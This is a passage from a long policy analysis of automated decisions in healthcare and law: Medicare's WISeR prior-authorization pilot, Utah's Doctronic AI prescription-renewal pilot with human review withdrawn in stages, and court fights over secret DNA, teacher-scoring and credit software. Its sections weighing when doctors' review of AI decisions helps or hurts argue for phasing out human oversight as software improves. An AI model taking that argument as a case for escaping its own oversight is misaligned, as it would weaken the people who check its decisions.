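Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old former mailman, asked for a spinal injection in February. The company refused the request on 4 March and approved it on 30 March, more than seven weeks after he first asked. While he waited, he was in too much pain to leave the house. He tried to pay for the injection himself, but his provider would not accept the money while it was contesting the refusal. He has been able to walk again since the injection. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes how Bill Curry, an Oklahoma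 cattle farmer, drove two and a half hours to get his usual injection and learned on arrival that he now needed approval. He had to make the trip again about a month later.

These delays add up even when every decision is correct. If 80 out of 100 patients are approved after 18 days instead of 3, they wait a combined 1,200 extra days for treatment that Medicare covers.

A small staff shortage is enough to cause long waits. If 100 requests a day need a clinician and the clinicians can handle only 90, the backlog will exceed three days' work in less than six weeks. The company must then hire more people, miss its deadline or spend less time on each case. CMS measures timeliness and can penalize late decisions, but hurried reviews are hard to detect from outside the company. A deadline without a staffing requirement can therefore make human review worse.

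Taking easy cases away from clinicians would help more. Automatic approvals do this, as will the exemption CMS plans for reliable doctors. Doctors will qualify if they make at least ten requests and get at least 90% of them approved. But ten requests is such a small sample that a doctor whose requests deserved approval only 80% of the time would have more than a one-in-three chance of qualifying by luck.

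Delay would matter more if the pilot grew. EFF found a June 2025 planning document in which CMS considered adding more urgent services in later years, including cancer treatment and air ambulances.

### Fewer treatments, for unknown reasons

In October 2026, Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University published a research letter in JAMA with an early estimate of the pilot's effect. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) summarises it. Neprash and Barnett used electronic health records to compare the six pilot states with the rest of the country from 2024 to mid-2026. In the pilot's first six months, patients in those states had 15% fewer spinal injections than trends elsewhere would predict. Use of the other targeted services was nearly 20% lower.

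Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, reports that spinal injections fell by 7% in the pilot states and rose by 14% elsewhere. A pilot state that had 100 injections before would have had 114 if it had followed the trend in the other states, but it had 93. On these raw figures, that is 18% fewer than expected, close to the researchers' own estimate of 15%.

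Neprash and Barnett also looked at services that CMS had planned to include but never did. Use of these services fell by 2% in the pilot states and rose by 5% elsewhere, a difference that was not statistically significant. Prior authorization therefore probably caused most of the drop in the targeted services. Something else may have made a smaller contribution, because the same calculation gives a shortfall of about 7% for the services that needed no approval.

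The data included people who weren't on Medicare, so the effect on patients who needed approval may have been larger. If half of the people getting injections had traditional Medicare and the pilot didn't affect the others, a 15% fall overall would mean a 30% fall among those who needed approval.

CMS wanted use to fall, but the study can't determine "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary", as Neprash put it. It also can't separate refusals from other causes, since some doctors may have stopped offering a treatment to avoid the paperwork and some patients may just have been waiting for treatment. Use recovered somewhat in the second three months, which could mean that delayed treatments were taking place or that doctors had learned what to write in their requests.

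Results from Ohio could help separate these causes. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was. If it did so, refusals can't explain any drop in Ohio during that time. Results for each state, compared with the dates when each company began refusing requests, would be more informative than the combined figure.

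Auditing refusals would still miss patients whose doctors never sent a request. To learn whether those patients were harmed, researchers would have to compare outcomes for people with similar conditions inside and outside the pilot states, including how many ended up taking opioids. Andrew Jones, who runs a hospital group in Wenatchee, Washington, told Cantwell's office that he feared some of his patients would turn to addictive painkillers.

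### The pilot in Congress

In *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), GAO concluded that the notice launching WISeR substantially affected the rights and obligations of patients and providers, so CMS should have submitted it to Congress as a rule. This gave opponents a way to challenge the pilot, because Congress can vote to overturn such rules. But on 16 July the Senate voted 50 to 46, along party lines, against taking up a resolution to overturn the notice.

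WISeR has opponents in both parties. In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would have banned federal spending on WISeR or any similar programme in traditional Medicare. Hanson reports that the bill stalled and that Congress instead passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running. That law expires on 11 December 2026, so opponents could try to put the ban into the next spending bill. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January, and their House task force on healthcare costs has recommended ending the pilot.

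## Prescription renewals in Utah: withdrawing human review in stages

Under an arrangement announced in January 2026, Utah is testing an AI system that renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions, and doctors gradually stop checking each decision. Medicare's pilot, by contrast, requires a clinician to confirm every refusal, and some patients wait weeks for an answer. Utah's AI office and Doctronic, the New York start-up that built the AI system, say patients run out of medicine while waiting for a busy doctor to approve a routine request. If the software decides at least as well as the doctor, requiring the doctor's approval could do more harm than good.

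US law normally lets only licensed professionals prescribe, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive state rules for a limited time so that a company can test an AI product. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. The terms for one company, Doctronic, are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although the title calls it a draft, the parties signed the agreement in October 2025. It runs for 12 months, and the state can extend it once by up to 12 more.

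### How a renewal works

A patient proves their identity online and sends a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The system compares the photo with records from Surescripts, a network that shows which prescriptions pharmacies have filled. It then asks about the condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent blood tests. If it finds a renewal appropriate, it sends the pharmacy a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, marked as coming from an AI system. It can't start a new drug or change a treatment plan. Medical Economics (2026) gives the fee as $4.

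The system must hand the case to a doctor if it detects conflicting information, if Surescripts has a newer prescription with a different dose, if the case falls outside clinical guidelines, or if the patient may have a complication from the drug. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to one. The agreement also requires a handover when a case is too complex, but doesn't define what counts as too complex.

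The agreement lists 192 drugs, including common pills for blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and depression, as well as inhalers, contraceptives, vitamins and blood thinners. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes controlled drugs, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is loose, since the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which the memo says kidney tests are relevant.

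### The first 250 patients

In the first phase of the signed agreement, doctors must check the decisions for the first 250 patients, whatever drugs they take, before a prescription goes to the pharmacy. In the second, they check every decision for the next 1,000 patients after the prescription has gone to the pharmacy. In the third, they check 5–10% of renewals each month. Medical Economics reported that doctors would check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, which is much more than the agreement requires.

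The list has nine drug classes, so 250 checks per class would have meant 2,250 checks. One class contains five anti-clotting drugs, some of which can cause dangerous bleeding. If requests were spread evenly over the 192 drugs, only six or seven of the first 250 patients would request one of these five. By the White House's standard, human consideration ends with the first phase, because after that a doctor sees most cases only once the decision has taken effect, if at all.

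In July the company expected to fully automate renewals soon, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026). But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in its first phase seven months after it began. The article also says that the company will check only 10% of cases in the second phase, which would be far fewer than the agreement requires.

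### The medical board's objections

The agreement provided for sharing results with the state medical board, but nobody told the board about the pilot until it was running. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend it. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every renewal requires a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects and interactions with other drugs, and that without one a patient can stay on an outdated treatment for years.

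The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials pointed out that a doctor still reviewed every decision. That was a fair answer for the first phase, but the board was also worried about what would happen without that review.

Board members' criticism of particular drugs had more effect. In May the AI office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and stopping the system from renewing short steroid courses by itself. For three drugs that prevent clots, it proposed that the system ask about signs of bleeding before every renewal and refer any patient who reported one to a doctor. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides later prepared for the board, says that one drug has come off the list and that the process for certain others is clearer.

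### The case for removing the reviewer

One argument against a fixed rule of human consideration is that waiting can harm patients. The AI office cites an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and says that new patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment. It also cites research linking about 125,000 US deaths a year to people not taking their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that difficulty getting a prescription causes about 30% of the problem. His figure includes people who can't afford their medicine, whom faster renewals won't help. But someone with high blood pressure who goes three weeks without pills while waiting for a renewal is at risk.

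A reviewer can make a good system worse. Suppose a system decides 1,000 requests and gets 95% right. A doctor then corrects 60% of its mistakes but wrongly overrides 4% of its correct decisions. The doctor fixes 30 mistakes and makes 38 new ones, so accuracy falls to 94.2%. The table uses the same invented correction and override rates for better and worse systems.

| System's accuracy | Mistakes fixed | Mistakes added | Accuracy after review |
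|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 120 | 32 | 88.8% |
| 90% | 60 | 36 | 92.4% |
| 95% | 30 | 38 | 94.2% |
| 99% | 6 | 40 | 95.6% |

In general, review improves accuracy only if

share of mistakes corrected × system's error rate > share of correct decisions overridden × system's accuracy

When the software is 95% accurate, a doctor's overrides fix more errors than they cause only if the doctor is more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong decision as a right one. At 99% accuracy, that ratio must exceed 99. A review rule that made sense when the software was poor can therefore become harmful as the software improves, even if the doctors are as good as ever.

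This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is its main weakness. A doctor who overrides a renewal in Utah usually wants more information, such as a blood test. Suppose all the system's mistakes are wrong approvals, and each is ten times as bad as a needless request for information. The doctor's review is then clearly worthwhile at 95% accuracy and still slightly worthwhile at 99%.

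Renewals are also a counterexample to the White House's idea that software can make favorable decisions by itself. Patients get what they asked for, but a mistaken renewal can injure them. For blood thinners, approvals need a doctor's attention at least as much as refusals do. Utah's list also includes vitamin C, for which it is hard to see why either decision would need a doctor.

### Do doctors improve on the software?

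Some medical software is already more accurate than the doctors who might review it. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) compares the company's system with generalist physicians on simulated cases, where both could ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. Letting those physicians replace the system's diagnosis with their own could easily have made the results worse, but these scores don't show how often they would have done so after seeing its answer.

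Older research suggests this risk is real. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Combining them tended to help where people were more accurate than the AI and to hurt where they were less accurate. The average is weak evidence about current medical systems, but the pattern is what one would expect from the table above.

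Doctors can also fail by accepting bad advice, as the résumé screeners did. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, they planted errors in the advice on three cases. All the doctors had trained in using AI, but those given the errors scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. A reviewer who follows every recommendation doesn't change the system's accuracy but does delay the decision.

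Doctronic's own study covered 500 online urgent-care visits. Its system's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2% of cases, a result Deseret News (2026) reported when the pilot was announced. The leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. The system and the doctor often named different illnesses but proposed the same treatment, which makes the 99% less impressive. Doctronic's two founders co-wrote the study, which also didn't test whether the system can tell when someone should stop taking a long-term drug.

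### What Utah's reviewing doctors found

According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the pilot's first five months and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommendations and wanted more information about the rest. They considered the system overcautious in 31% of the cases it passed on.

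Fierce Healthcare adds that a second doctor reviewed the recommendations the first had questioned and would usually have renewed the prescription. At least one of the two doctors accepted 97% of all the recommendations. So for every 100 requests, the system recommended about six renewals that the first doctor questioned and that would have gone to the pharmacy without a reviewer. Neither doctor would have approved two of those six without more information.

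The 97% is too high, because only the recommendations that the first doctor questioned got a second opinion. If a second doctor had also reviewed the accepted recommendations and questioned 5% of them, nearly 14% of all recommendations would have been questioned by at least one doctor. In addition, the reviewers worked for Doctronic and relied on the information its system had gathered, so they could miss a problem the system had not asked about.

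According to the state's slides, reviewers agree with the system as often as they agree with each other, and the disagreements generally involved mild risks. This is encouraging, because if doctors often disagree among themselves, some of the 9% reflects differences of opinion rather than errors. But the software can match doctors' rate of agreement and still make different and more dangerous mistakes. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, told the board that agreement rates alone can't establish safety. It wants independent evidence on whether the system misses important problems, wrongly approves or refuses renewals, or does worse for some groups of patients.

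Utah's agreement with Doctronic lists the rate at which doctors agree with the system as a benchmark, but Utah hasn't said what rate is required. In a similar pilot with Legion Health, whose system renews some psychiatric drugs, the Utah Department of Commerce requires agreement above 98% in the first phase and 99% in the second. Neither of Doctronic's rates, 91% and 97%, would meet those requirements. However, if doctors agree with each other only about nine times in ten, the easiest way to reach 98% is to have reviewers who defer to the system. It would be better to have the doctors decide before they see its recommendation.

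### Information that neither reviewer has

In a simulated case, anyone who asks can get the relevant facts, but real patients forget things. Suppose a hospital takes a man off a blood-pressure drug after a fall, but the pharmacy's record still shows the prescription. If he asks for a renewal and doesn't mention the fall, the software may well approve it, and a doctor who reviews the same record and answers probably will too. The judge in Dane County could improve on the risk score partly because he had other information. A doctor reviewing renewals in Utah also needs information that the software doesn't have.

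The AI office considered requiring Doctronic to retrieve each patient's full medical record or arrange an online appointment. In May it recommended that the company only encourage these steps and record why patients declined. It argued that a strict requirement would exclude many people who have no regular doctor, and that ordinary renewals are often no more thorough. Clinicians covering for a colleague approve requests from a queue with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can dispense an emergency supply of some drugs without asking the prescriber.

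That is a fair comparison for people who would otherwise get a hasty renewal or none. But the office also admitted that missing records matter most in chronic illness, which the pilot covers. It proposed stricter requirements for the riskier drugs. For the three anti-clotting drugs, it wanted current laboratory results on file and regular visits to a doctor. Requiring more information for riskier drugs makes more sense than applying one rule to all 192.

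### Rare failures

About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses, but the office thought harm to typical users was unlikely.

A clean record among a few hundred patients can't rule out rare but serious harm. If nothing serious happens to 250 patients, the true rate of serious harm could still be about 1.2%. If the system made a dangerous mistake once in 2,000 renewals and each patient requested one renewal, reviewers would have about a 12% chance of seeing any such mistake in the first phase, and less than a 50% chance over the first two phases combined.

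The monthly samples in the third phase would do little to catch this mistake. At 1,000 renewals a month, the system would make it about six times a year, and reviewers checking 5–10% of cases would see it once every 20 to 40 months. They would do better to check every blood thinner renewal and very few vitamin renewals. Doctors miss some rare mistakes too, but a fault in the software can affect everyone who uses it, not just one doctor's patients.

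### Accountability and consent

John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability". Doctronic's original terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May the AI office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. According to the state's slides, the updated terms clarify liability.

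The agreement preserves an injured patient's right to sue and makes Doctronic cover claims against the state's AI office and licensing division. It also protects doctors from professional discipline if their only role is to be the named prescriber on a renewal. The company says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. But the health-law scholar Michelle Mello says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not yet worked out who is liable when such a system causes harm.

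Accountability is a strong reason to settle who is liable before doctors stop reviewing renewals, but a weaker reason to keep them checking each case. A company can accept full responsibility for its software's decisions, and a doctor whose name is on prescriptions they haven't seen adds little accountability. As a separate protection, Doctronic has to tell patients that they are dealing with AI, get their consent and let them ask for a doctor. That option is only useful if a doctor is available before the patient's medication runs out.

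### What would justify the next phase

Utah is doing several things right. It is withdrawing review gradually, has published the agreement and the drug list, and can stop the pilot at any time. But the agreement does not include some of the measurements that would show whether doctors can safely stop reviewing renewals.

| Evidence needed | What Utah has |
|---|---|
| A pass mark set in advance | None for Doctronic |
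| Doctors' decisions made without seeing the system's recommendation | No such requirement in the agreement |
| Enough cases for each high-risk drug | A count of patients across all drugs |
| Patients' health after a renewal | Reports of any harm Doctronic learns about |
| Waiting times and missed doses, compared with ordinary renewals | Measures of benefit planned for later phases, but no comparison group |
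| Checks by someone outside the company | An independent evaluation, begun in 2026 |

A randomised comparison would be the most useful addition. Once the system had passed the first phase, Utah could release a random half of the low-risk renewals immediately and hold the other half for a doctor, then compare missed doses, side effects and hospital visits. This would measure the harm from waiting as well as the harm from mistakes, but it would take more patients than the agreement provides for. The state would need about 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious problems from 1% to 2%, while the first two phases cover 1,250 altogether.

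Utah expanded its programme in October with three pilots covering first prescriptions for acne, prescription renewals, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). All three could eventually run without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, 2026). These pilots have outside evaluators, which is an improvement. But Mello had warned that approving one use of AI can quickly lead to much broader ones, and the acne pilot goes considerably further than renewals. When Doctronic's system renews a prescription, a clinician has already examined the patient's problem and chosen the drug, so success with renewals would be weak evidence that software can safely make those decisions itself.

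## Secret software in court: DNA analysis, teacher scores and credit scores

Utah could set conditions for Doctronic because the company needed the state's permission to prescribe. A defendant, a teacher or a phone customer has no such leverage over a company whose software has counted against them. If they ask how the software works, the company often says this is a trade secret. Courts in New Jersey, Texas and Luxembourg have each handled that claim differently.

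### What a trade secret protects

A trade secret is business information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. US law generally requires the owner to show this value and take reasonable measures to keep the information secret (Graves and Katyal, 2021, *From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion*). The owner doesn't have to register anything, and the protection lasts as long as the secret does. A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly, but the inventor must publish the invention to get it. A software company can use both. Cybergenetics, a Pittsburgh firm, patented its DNA program TrueAllele but kept the source code, the instructions its programmers wrote, out of the patent documents.

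Graves and Katyal argue that companies and governments increasingly use the trade secret label to hide information that has little to do with competition. In 2020, for example, the US Treasury Secretary called the names of businesses that had received pandemic loans "proprietary information". The government soon agreed to name those with larger loans.

A DNA program's source code is a much better candidate for trade secret protection, since rival firms sell similar programs. But a person judged by software may still need to see its code. They can find a wrong date of birth in their own records, and they can criticise an unsuitable formula if they have a description of the method. If the program doesn't do what its designers describe, though, only the code or extensive testing will reveal it.

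### Pickett and the DNA on the revolver

In April 2017 two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They chased and arrested Corey Pickett and another man, and police found a revolver and a ski mask along Pickett's route. Analysts using ordinary DNA methods linked him to the mask but couldn't interpret the samples from the guns. Prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose TrueAllele software linked Pickett to the revolver as well.

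TrueAllele is meant for samples that contain very little DNA or a mixture from several people. It runs simulations of who might have contributed and calculates a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA data if the defendant contributed ÷ probability of the data if an unrelated person contributed instead

A likelihood ratio of 1,000 doesn't mean the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the defendant contributed. If 10,000 other people could equally well have left the DNA, about ten of them would fit the data by chance.

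The trial judge held a hearing on whether scientists accepted the method widely enough for a jury to hear the result. Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, testified for the prosecution. Before questioning him, Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code and the records of its development. The New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021) sets out the terms each side proposed.

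| | Cybergenetics' first offer | Defence proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who looks | An expert hired by the defence, with no interest in competing products | Experts who accept the court's order, with no commercial interest in competing software |
| Where | At a time and place the company chooses, under supervision and on video | At a stand-alone computer the company provides |
| Tools | Pen and paper, with all notes handed to the company | Any necessary software, notes, and screenshots of relevant lines |
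| Penalty | An automatic $1 million for any breach | Civil and criminal sanctions for a wilful breach |

The company and prosecutors later accepted a court order instead of a private contract, agreed to let the expert keep the notes and offered a room at the prosecutor's office. But they still insisted on handwritten notes, supervision and the automatic penalty, and wanted the defence to buy $3 million of liability insurance. In June 2020 the trial judge refused the defence's request.

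The appeals court reversed that decision in February 2021. It held that if prosecutors rely on new DNA software of this kind, a defendant who shows a particular need can have the source code and related records under a protective order, which sets who may see confidential material and how they may use it. A judge must consider whether the request has a rational basis, including expert support; how specific it is; how the court can protect the company's property; and anything unusual about the case. Pickett met this test largely because Nathan Adams, a systems engineer who had examined two rival programs, explained in detail what he needed and why.

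Perlin had testified that someone reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to get through TrueAllele's 170,000 lines of code. The judges took this as proof that an inspection with pen and paper would be useless. An expert with proper tools searches a program, runs it and tests the parts that look suspicious, rather than reading it from start to finish.

Prosecutors also relied on 36 validation studies. Only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin had written six of those and advised on the seventh. None tested whether the code correctly carried out the published method. Eighteen courts had refused access to the code, but the judges found that these courts had mostly relied on Perlin's testimony, his studies and one another's rulings.

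The appeals court left the wording of the protective order to the trial judge but gave some guidance. It found no earlier case with an automatic financial penalty like the one Cybergenetics wanted. A model order from the federal court in Northern California, which hears some of the world's most valuable patent disputes, has no financial penalty and lets experts print parts of the code. Courts can already punish a breach as contempt.

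Thirteen days later, prosecutors asked the appeals court to reconsider, according to Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021). New Jersey judges were still citing the ruling in 2025, but it doesn't bind other states. In *The People v. John Wakefield* (DiFiore, 2022), New York's highest court accepted evidence from the same program, TrueAllele, and upheld a refusal to disclose its code.

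### What examiners found in New York's program

The strongest evidence for the New Jersey ruling came from the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), a DNA program that New York City's medical examiner had developed and used in thousands of prosecutions. A federal judge ordered the office to disclose the code, and Adams examined it. He found that the program did not follow the method described in its validation studies. One function removed locations on the DNA from the calculation, without notifying the user, if the frequencies there added up to more than 0.97. The published studies didn't mention this function.

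The effect can be large because such programs multiply the ratios from separate locations. Suppose 14 locations give a combined ratio of 1,000, and a fifteenth gives 0.01 because the suspect's DNA fits badly there. The result is 10 with all 15 locations, but 1,000 if the program drops the fifteenth. Dropping a location that fits the suspect well would lower the result, but two computer scientists, Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews, told the New Jersey court that the function tended to overestimate the likelihood of guilt.

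Several validation studies of FST did not reveal the problem, possibly because programmers added the function after one of them. The medical examiner's office later stopped using the program. The wider public could examine the code only after ProPublica obtained an order for its release.

The New Jersey court's other main example, a rival program called STRmix, was weaker. The judges wrote that a coding error had produced false results in 60 cases, but noted in a footnote that the original and corrected ratios appeared to be the same. They also acknowledged that testing had found STRmix's errors before anyone inspected the code. STRmix (2021), a statement from the program's developers, objected to several claims in the briefs the court had received.

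### A review that found no fault

Experts for Paul Caneiro, whom New Jersey charged with murdering a family of four in 2018, examined the code of two versions of STRmix under protective orders. Adams had three days with the code in November 2022 but couldn't build a working copy, partly because he lacked a licence file. He therefore couldn't confirm that the code he saw was the version used in the case.

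Another defence expert, Paul Martin of Johns Hopkins University, thought both versions were professional and well written. He was concerned that the older one lacked a safeguard for numbers too large for the memory set aside for them. But the defence had not hired him to look for bugs, and he had studied only parts of the code in detail.

In *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, Lemieux (2025) found STRmix reliable and admitted the evidence. He gave Adams's opinions little weight, partly because Adams had not told the developers' representatives or the court that he was stuck. He also found that Heimdahl had repeated inaccurate newspaper claims about errors in DNA and breath-testing software.

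The judge relied mainly on tests with DNA from known people. In one study, STRmix wrongly included 1.35% of people who had not contributed and wrongly excluded 2.07% of those who had. Michael Coble, a prosecution expert, offered a more demanding check. A sound program should give a ratio above *x* to about one in *x* non-contributors. For example, if researchers compare a mixture with a million non-contributors, about 1,000 should get a ratio above 1,000. A much larger number would mean the program was faulty.

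In Pickett, the appeals court said that nobody can check a likelihood ratio against a true value, as one can check a breath test against a blood sample. Coble's test partly answers this argument, but it checks ratios only on average. An unusual DNA mixture can still trigger code that no test has run. FST's hidden function, for example, applied only under particular conditions.

The three years between Caneiro's request and the ruling are a real drawback of letting experts inspect code, although the reviews themselves took days. Most of the delay came from late expert reports, a change in the legal test and a dispute about the second version. The reviews also gave the court a favourable opinion of the code from an expert the defence had chosen, which validation studies couldn't provide.

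### Houston's teachers and a score nobody could check

Houston's school district used software called EVAAS, from the company SAS, to score teachers. The software compared pupils' test results with results predicted from earlier tests, and attributed the difference to the teacher. The district used the scores to help decide which teachers to dismiss. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the teachers' union and several teachers argued that this was unconstitutional because they couldn't check the scores.

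In a simplified example, a teacher has 20 pupils who beat their predicted results by an average of 2 points, but the district's records also assign her five pupils from another class, who fall short by an average of 12. The mistake moves her average from 2 points above prediction to 0.8 below. She could find it with the list of pupils and their predicted results. To check the predictions themselves, she would also need SAS's method, which SAS treated as a trade secret and withheld even from the district.

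The district conceded that nobody could independently verify a score. It had also told teachers that it wouldn't promptly correct a mistake in one person's score, because a correction would require paying to reanalyze the whole district, which could change everyone else's score.

In May 2017 US Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith ruled that the teachers' due process claim could go to trial. Their contracts gave them a legal interest in their jobs, so the district could not fire them without giving them a fair chance to contest its reasons. He dismissed their other claims, including that the scores were too unreliable to have any rational purpose, because the constitution lets governments use fairly imprecise methods. Eric Loomis had lost a similar argument in Wisconsin a year earlier because the court found his COMPAS score had not determined his sentence.

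Smith saw no need to order SAS to disclose its code. In his view, the district had a duty to treat teachers fairly, and SAS's secrecy did not excuse it from that duty. If the district couldn't meet the duty with secret software, it should stop using the scores for such decisions, and SAS could keep its code secret. Under a settlement that October, the district agreed not to use value-added scores as grounds for terminating teachers' contracts while the scores remained unverifiable. It also paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs.

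This approach lets the company keep its secrets, but it gives every public buyer a reason to insist on software that people can check. It also means teachers don't have to pay for an expert who can read code. However, the teachers never learned whether their scores had been correct.

The same remedy is less suited to criminal trials. Excluding all evidence from secret DNA software would protect some defendants, but the New Jersey court noted that others have used TrueAllele to try to clear themselves. The remedy also doesn't help people judged by private companies, which don't owe their customers due process under the US constitution.

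### An explanation for a €10 phone contract

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does entitle such customers to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused someone a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's finances inadequate. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide this information, and a federal court largely agreed. But the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, thought the company had already done enough. A Vienna court then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the customer was entitled to and how trade secrets affected it.

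In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data, in a form the person can understand. Providing a complex formula alone isn't enough. A company may be able to meet this duty by telling people how far different data would have changed the result. For example, it could write, "You scored 480 and needed 500. You lost 30 points because you moved house within the past year." This would show the customer what made the difference while revealing only a small part of the formula to competitors.

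A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the secret against the person's rights and decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice also held that EU law doesn't let a country decide the outcome in advance, as Austria did with a rule that generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret.

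This is the most practical of the three arrangements for ordinary customers, who are unlikely to hire a software expert over a €10 contract. Unlike the customer, an authority can compare the company's explanation with the real formula. But customers depend on how thorough the authority is. New York's medical examiner could have given a clear and sincere account of FST's published method, and an official who didn't run the program would have missed the hidden function.

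### Copying, gaming and validation

Companies reasonably fear that rivals will copy their code. Perlin said at least ten other groups had developed software similar to TrueAllele, and that rivals would value its code. Cybergenetics also endorses a Pennsylvania court's ruling that the company would be unable to market the program if people could get it free. That is a good argument against publishing the code, but a much weaker one against showing it to an expert under a court order. Courts allow such access in patent disputes between direct competitors, who have far more to gain from copying than a public defender does. By the time of a later federal case, Cybergenetics had let defence experts review its code, according to Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*.

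Another worry is that people who know the rules will change their behaviour just to get a better result. The risk depends on how easily someone can change an input without changing what it is supposed to measure. A suspect can't alter the DNA already on a gun. A borrower who learns that late payments lower a credit score can pay on time, which is what lenders want. But if a city checked every benefit claim above €500 and published that threshold, many people would claim €499. The city could instead show the threshold to an examiner bound to secrecy.

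Vendors also argue that validation studies make access to the source code unnecessary. Cybergenetics points out that none of the more than 35 studies of TrueAllele needed it. Testing is the best way to measure how often a program goes wrong, and reading code is a poor substitute. A court could reasonably refuse access if independent researchers had tested the same version on similar samples. In Pickett's case, the research group Upturn told the court that the version used was newer than all the studies, and that the developer or law enforcement had taken part in nearly all of them.

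### How to write a limited waiver

The White House did not specify the terms of a limited waiver, but the DNA cases show that those terms largely determine whether an examination can find anything.

A court must first decide who will examine the software. A defence expert has a strong motive to search for faults, and it was a defence expert who found those in FST. A neutral examiner may be less persistent, but one review can serve many people. A $50,000 review is too expensive for a single teacher or borrower, but split among 10,000 of them it costs $5 each. Neither kind of examiner should have a stake in a rival product. Both also need permission to consult others, because a software engineer may not know how DNA behaves and a biologist may not be able to read the code.

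What they may see should depend on the question in dispute. In the Lokken case, for example, source code would not show whether clinicians made the decisions. If the issue is whether the software works, a good start is the New Jersey court's list, which covers the code, design documents, test results, bug reports and the log of changes. Adams's experience with STRmix suggests adding a working copy of the exact version used, with any licences and instructions needed to run it. The order should also name someone at the company who must help if the software won't run.

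A locked room and a computer without internet access are reasonable ways to protect source code, but a ban on software tools is not, because programmers never meant code to be copied by hand. Video surveillance could show the company, and through it the prosecution, which parts of the program the defence plans to attack. A guard who checks for phones at the door would protect the code without watching the screen.

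Penalties should deter deliberate leaks without discouraging honest experts from reviewing the software. Cybergenetics' $1 million penalty would have applied even to a negligent leak. An expert who earned $20,000 for the review and saw a 2% risk of an accidental breach would face an expected loss equal to the fee. Contempt of court, loss of a professional licence and damages for proven harm are strong enough deterrents.

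The hardest term to settle is what the examiner may publish. Adams told the judge in Caneiro's case that earlier agreements prevented him from describing flaws he had seen in STRmix. The judge couldn't assess flaws that nobody described, and Adams's hints counted against him. An expert may find a serious fault in one case and be unable to warn anyone in the next. It would be better to seal the code but let the examiner describe any fault that could change a result. The company could have a few weeks to respond, and prosecutors would then have to notify everyone whose case used that version.

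### Examination without handing over the code

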